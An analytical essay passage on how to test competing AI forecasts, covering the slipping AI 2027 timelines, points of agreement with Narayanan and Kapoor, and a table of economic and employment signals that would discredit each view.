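Recent forecasters have given dates and then pushed them later. When Kokotajlo and four colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, three of the five gave median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031 for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything. By November their dates were 2030, 2035 and 2033, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The dates slipped by two to four years in seven months, when a slip of one year every year is enough to keep an event from getting any closer. Seven months is too short to judge anyone by, and a median is only the date by which a forecaster thinks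 the event is as likely as not to have happened. But if the dates were still slipping at that rate after several years, it would be fair to treat the forecast as failing.

### What would change each view

Many results that sound decisive would not show which forecasters are right. *Common Ground*, a joint essay by those three *AI 2027* authors and by Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow change, sets out what the two camps agree on. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for firm disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Both camps thought that AI might match experts on most existing benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. They also thought that it might still bungle a flight booking in 2029, and that people would still be doing most jobs early that year. OpenAI's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore counts less against Narayanan and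 Kapoor than against skeptics who never expected it, and steady employment until 2029 would not count against Kokotajlo.

These observations would do more to separate the views:

| Observation | What should lose credibility |
|---|---|
| American output per person grows faster than 2.5 percent a year for several years, while real wages stay weak and profits jump | The false-alarm argument |
| Many industries shed jobs in a recession and don't hire again in the recovery | The false-alarm argument |
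| By the end of 2035, firms widely use AI that matches top humans at virtually everything | Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation of slow change |
| AI does most office work better and more cheaply than people, yet office jobs and pay hold up for five years | The generality argument |
| Workers do equally well out of AI in rich countries with strong and weak labor protections | The mixed-record argument's emphasis on politics |
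| After AI has taken over most work, governments still change course when voters do | The forecast of gradual disempowerment |

The Economist's growth and job-loss signals need careful reading. A single year of growth above 2.5 percent means little, because output per person also jumps when an economy recovers from a slump, as America's did in 2021. A lack of fast growth isn't fully reassuring either, since displaced workers who find no new work add nothing to output. The recession test may be the most useful. The Economist observes that almost all of the routine jobs America has lost disappeared in downturns, so a few years without one would show little about what firms will do when they have to cut costs.

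Narayanan and Kapoor's view needs a clear test because it is compatible with so many outcomes. Derek Thompson, an American journalist, lists some of what they regard as normal for a new technology, including bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and an early period of safety chaos. In Asterisk, they accept that their view will have failed if AI that can do virtually everything people do is developed and deployed within a decade. Narayanan also said he would significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, according to a commenter on *Is “AI as normal technology” a misnomer?*. Unless the two sides agree on how reliable that assistant has to be, each can claim that the result supports its view.

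The claim that general AI is near can also be tested by a date. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects AI to start improving itself in a runaway loop within "2 - 10 years". If that hasn't happened by the end of 2035, we should count the claim as false, like Simon's, and be more skeptical the next time someone calls a machine general.

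Amodei's forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs can be tested sooner, in about mid-2031. If the trend since ChatGPT continues, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI will by then be about a quarter below its November 2022 level. If the fall is no larger than that even though AI is much more capable than it is now, this should count against the generality view. It would suggest either that AI is less general than its test scores imply or that firms keep giving beginners work that AI could do.
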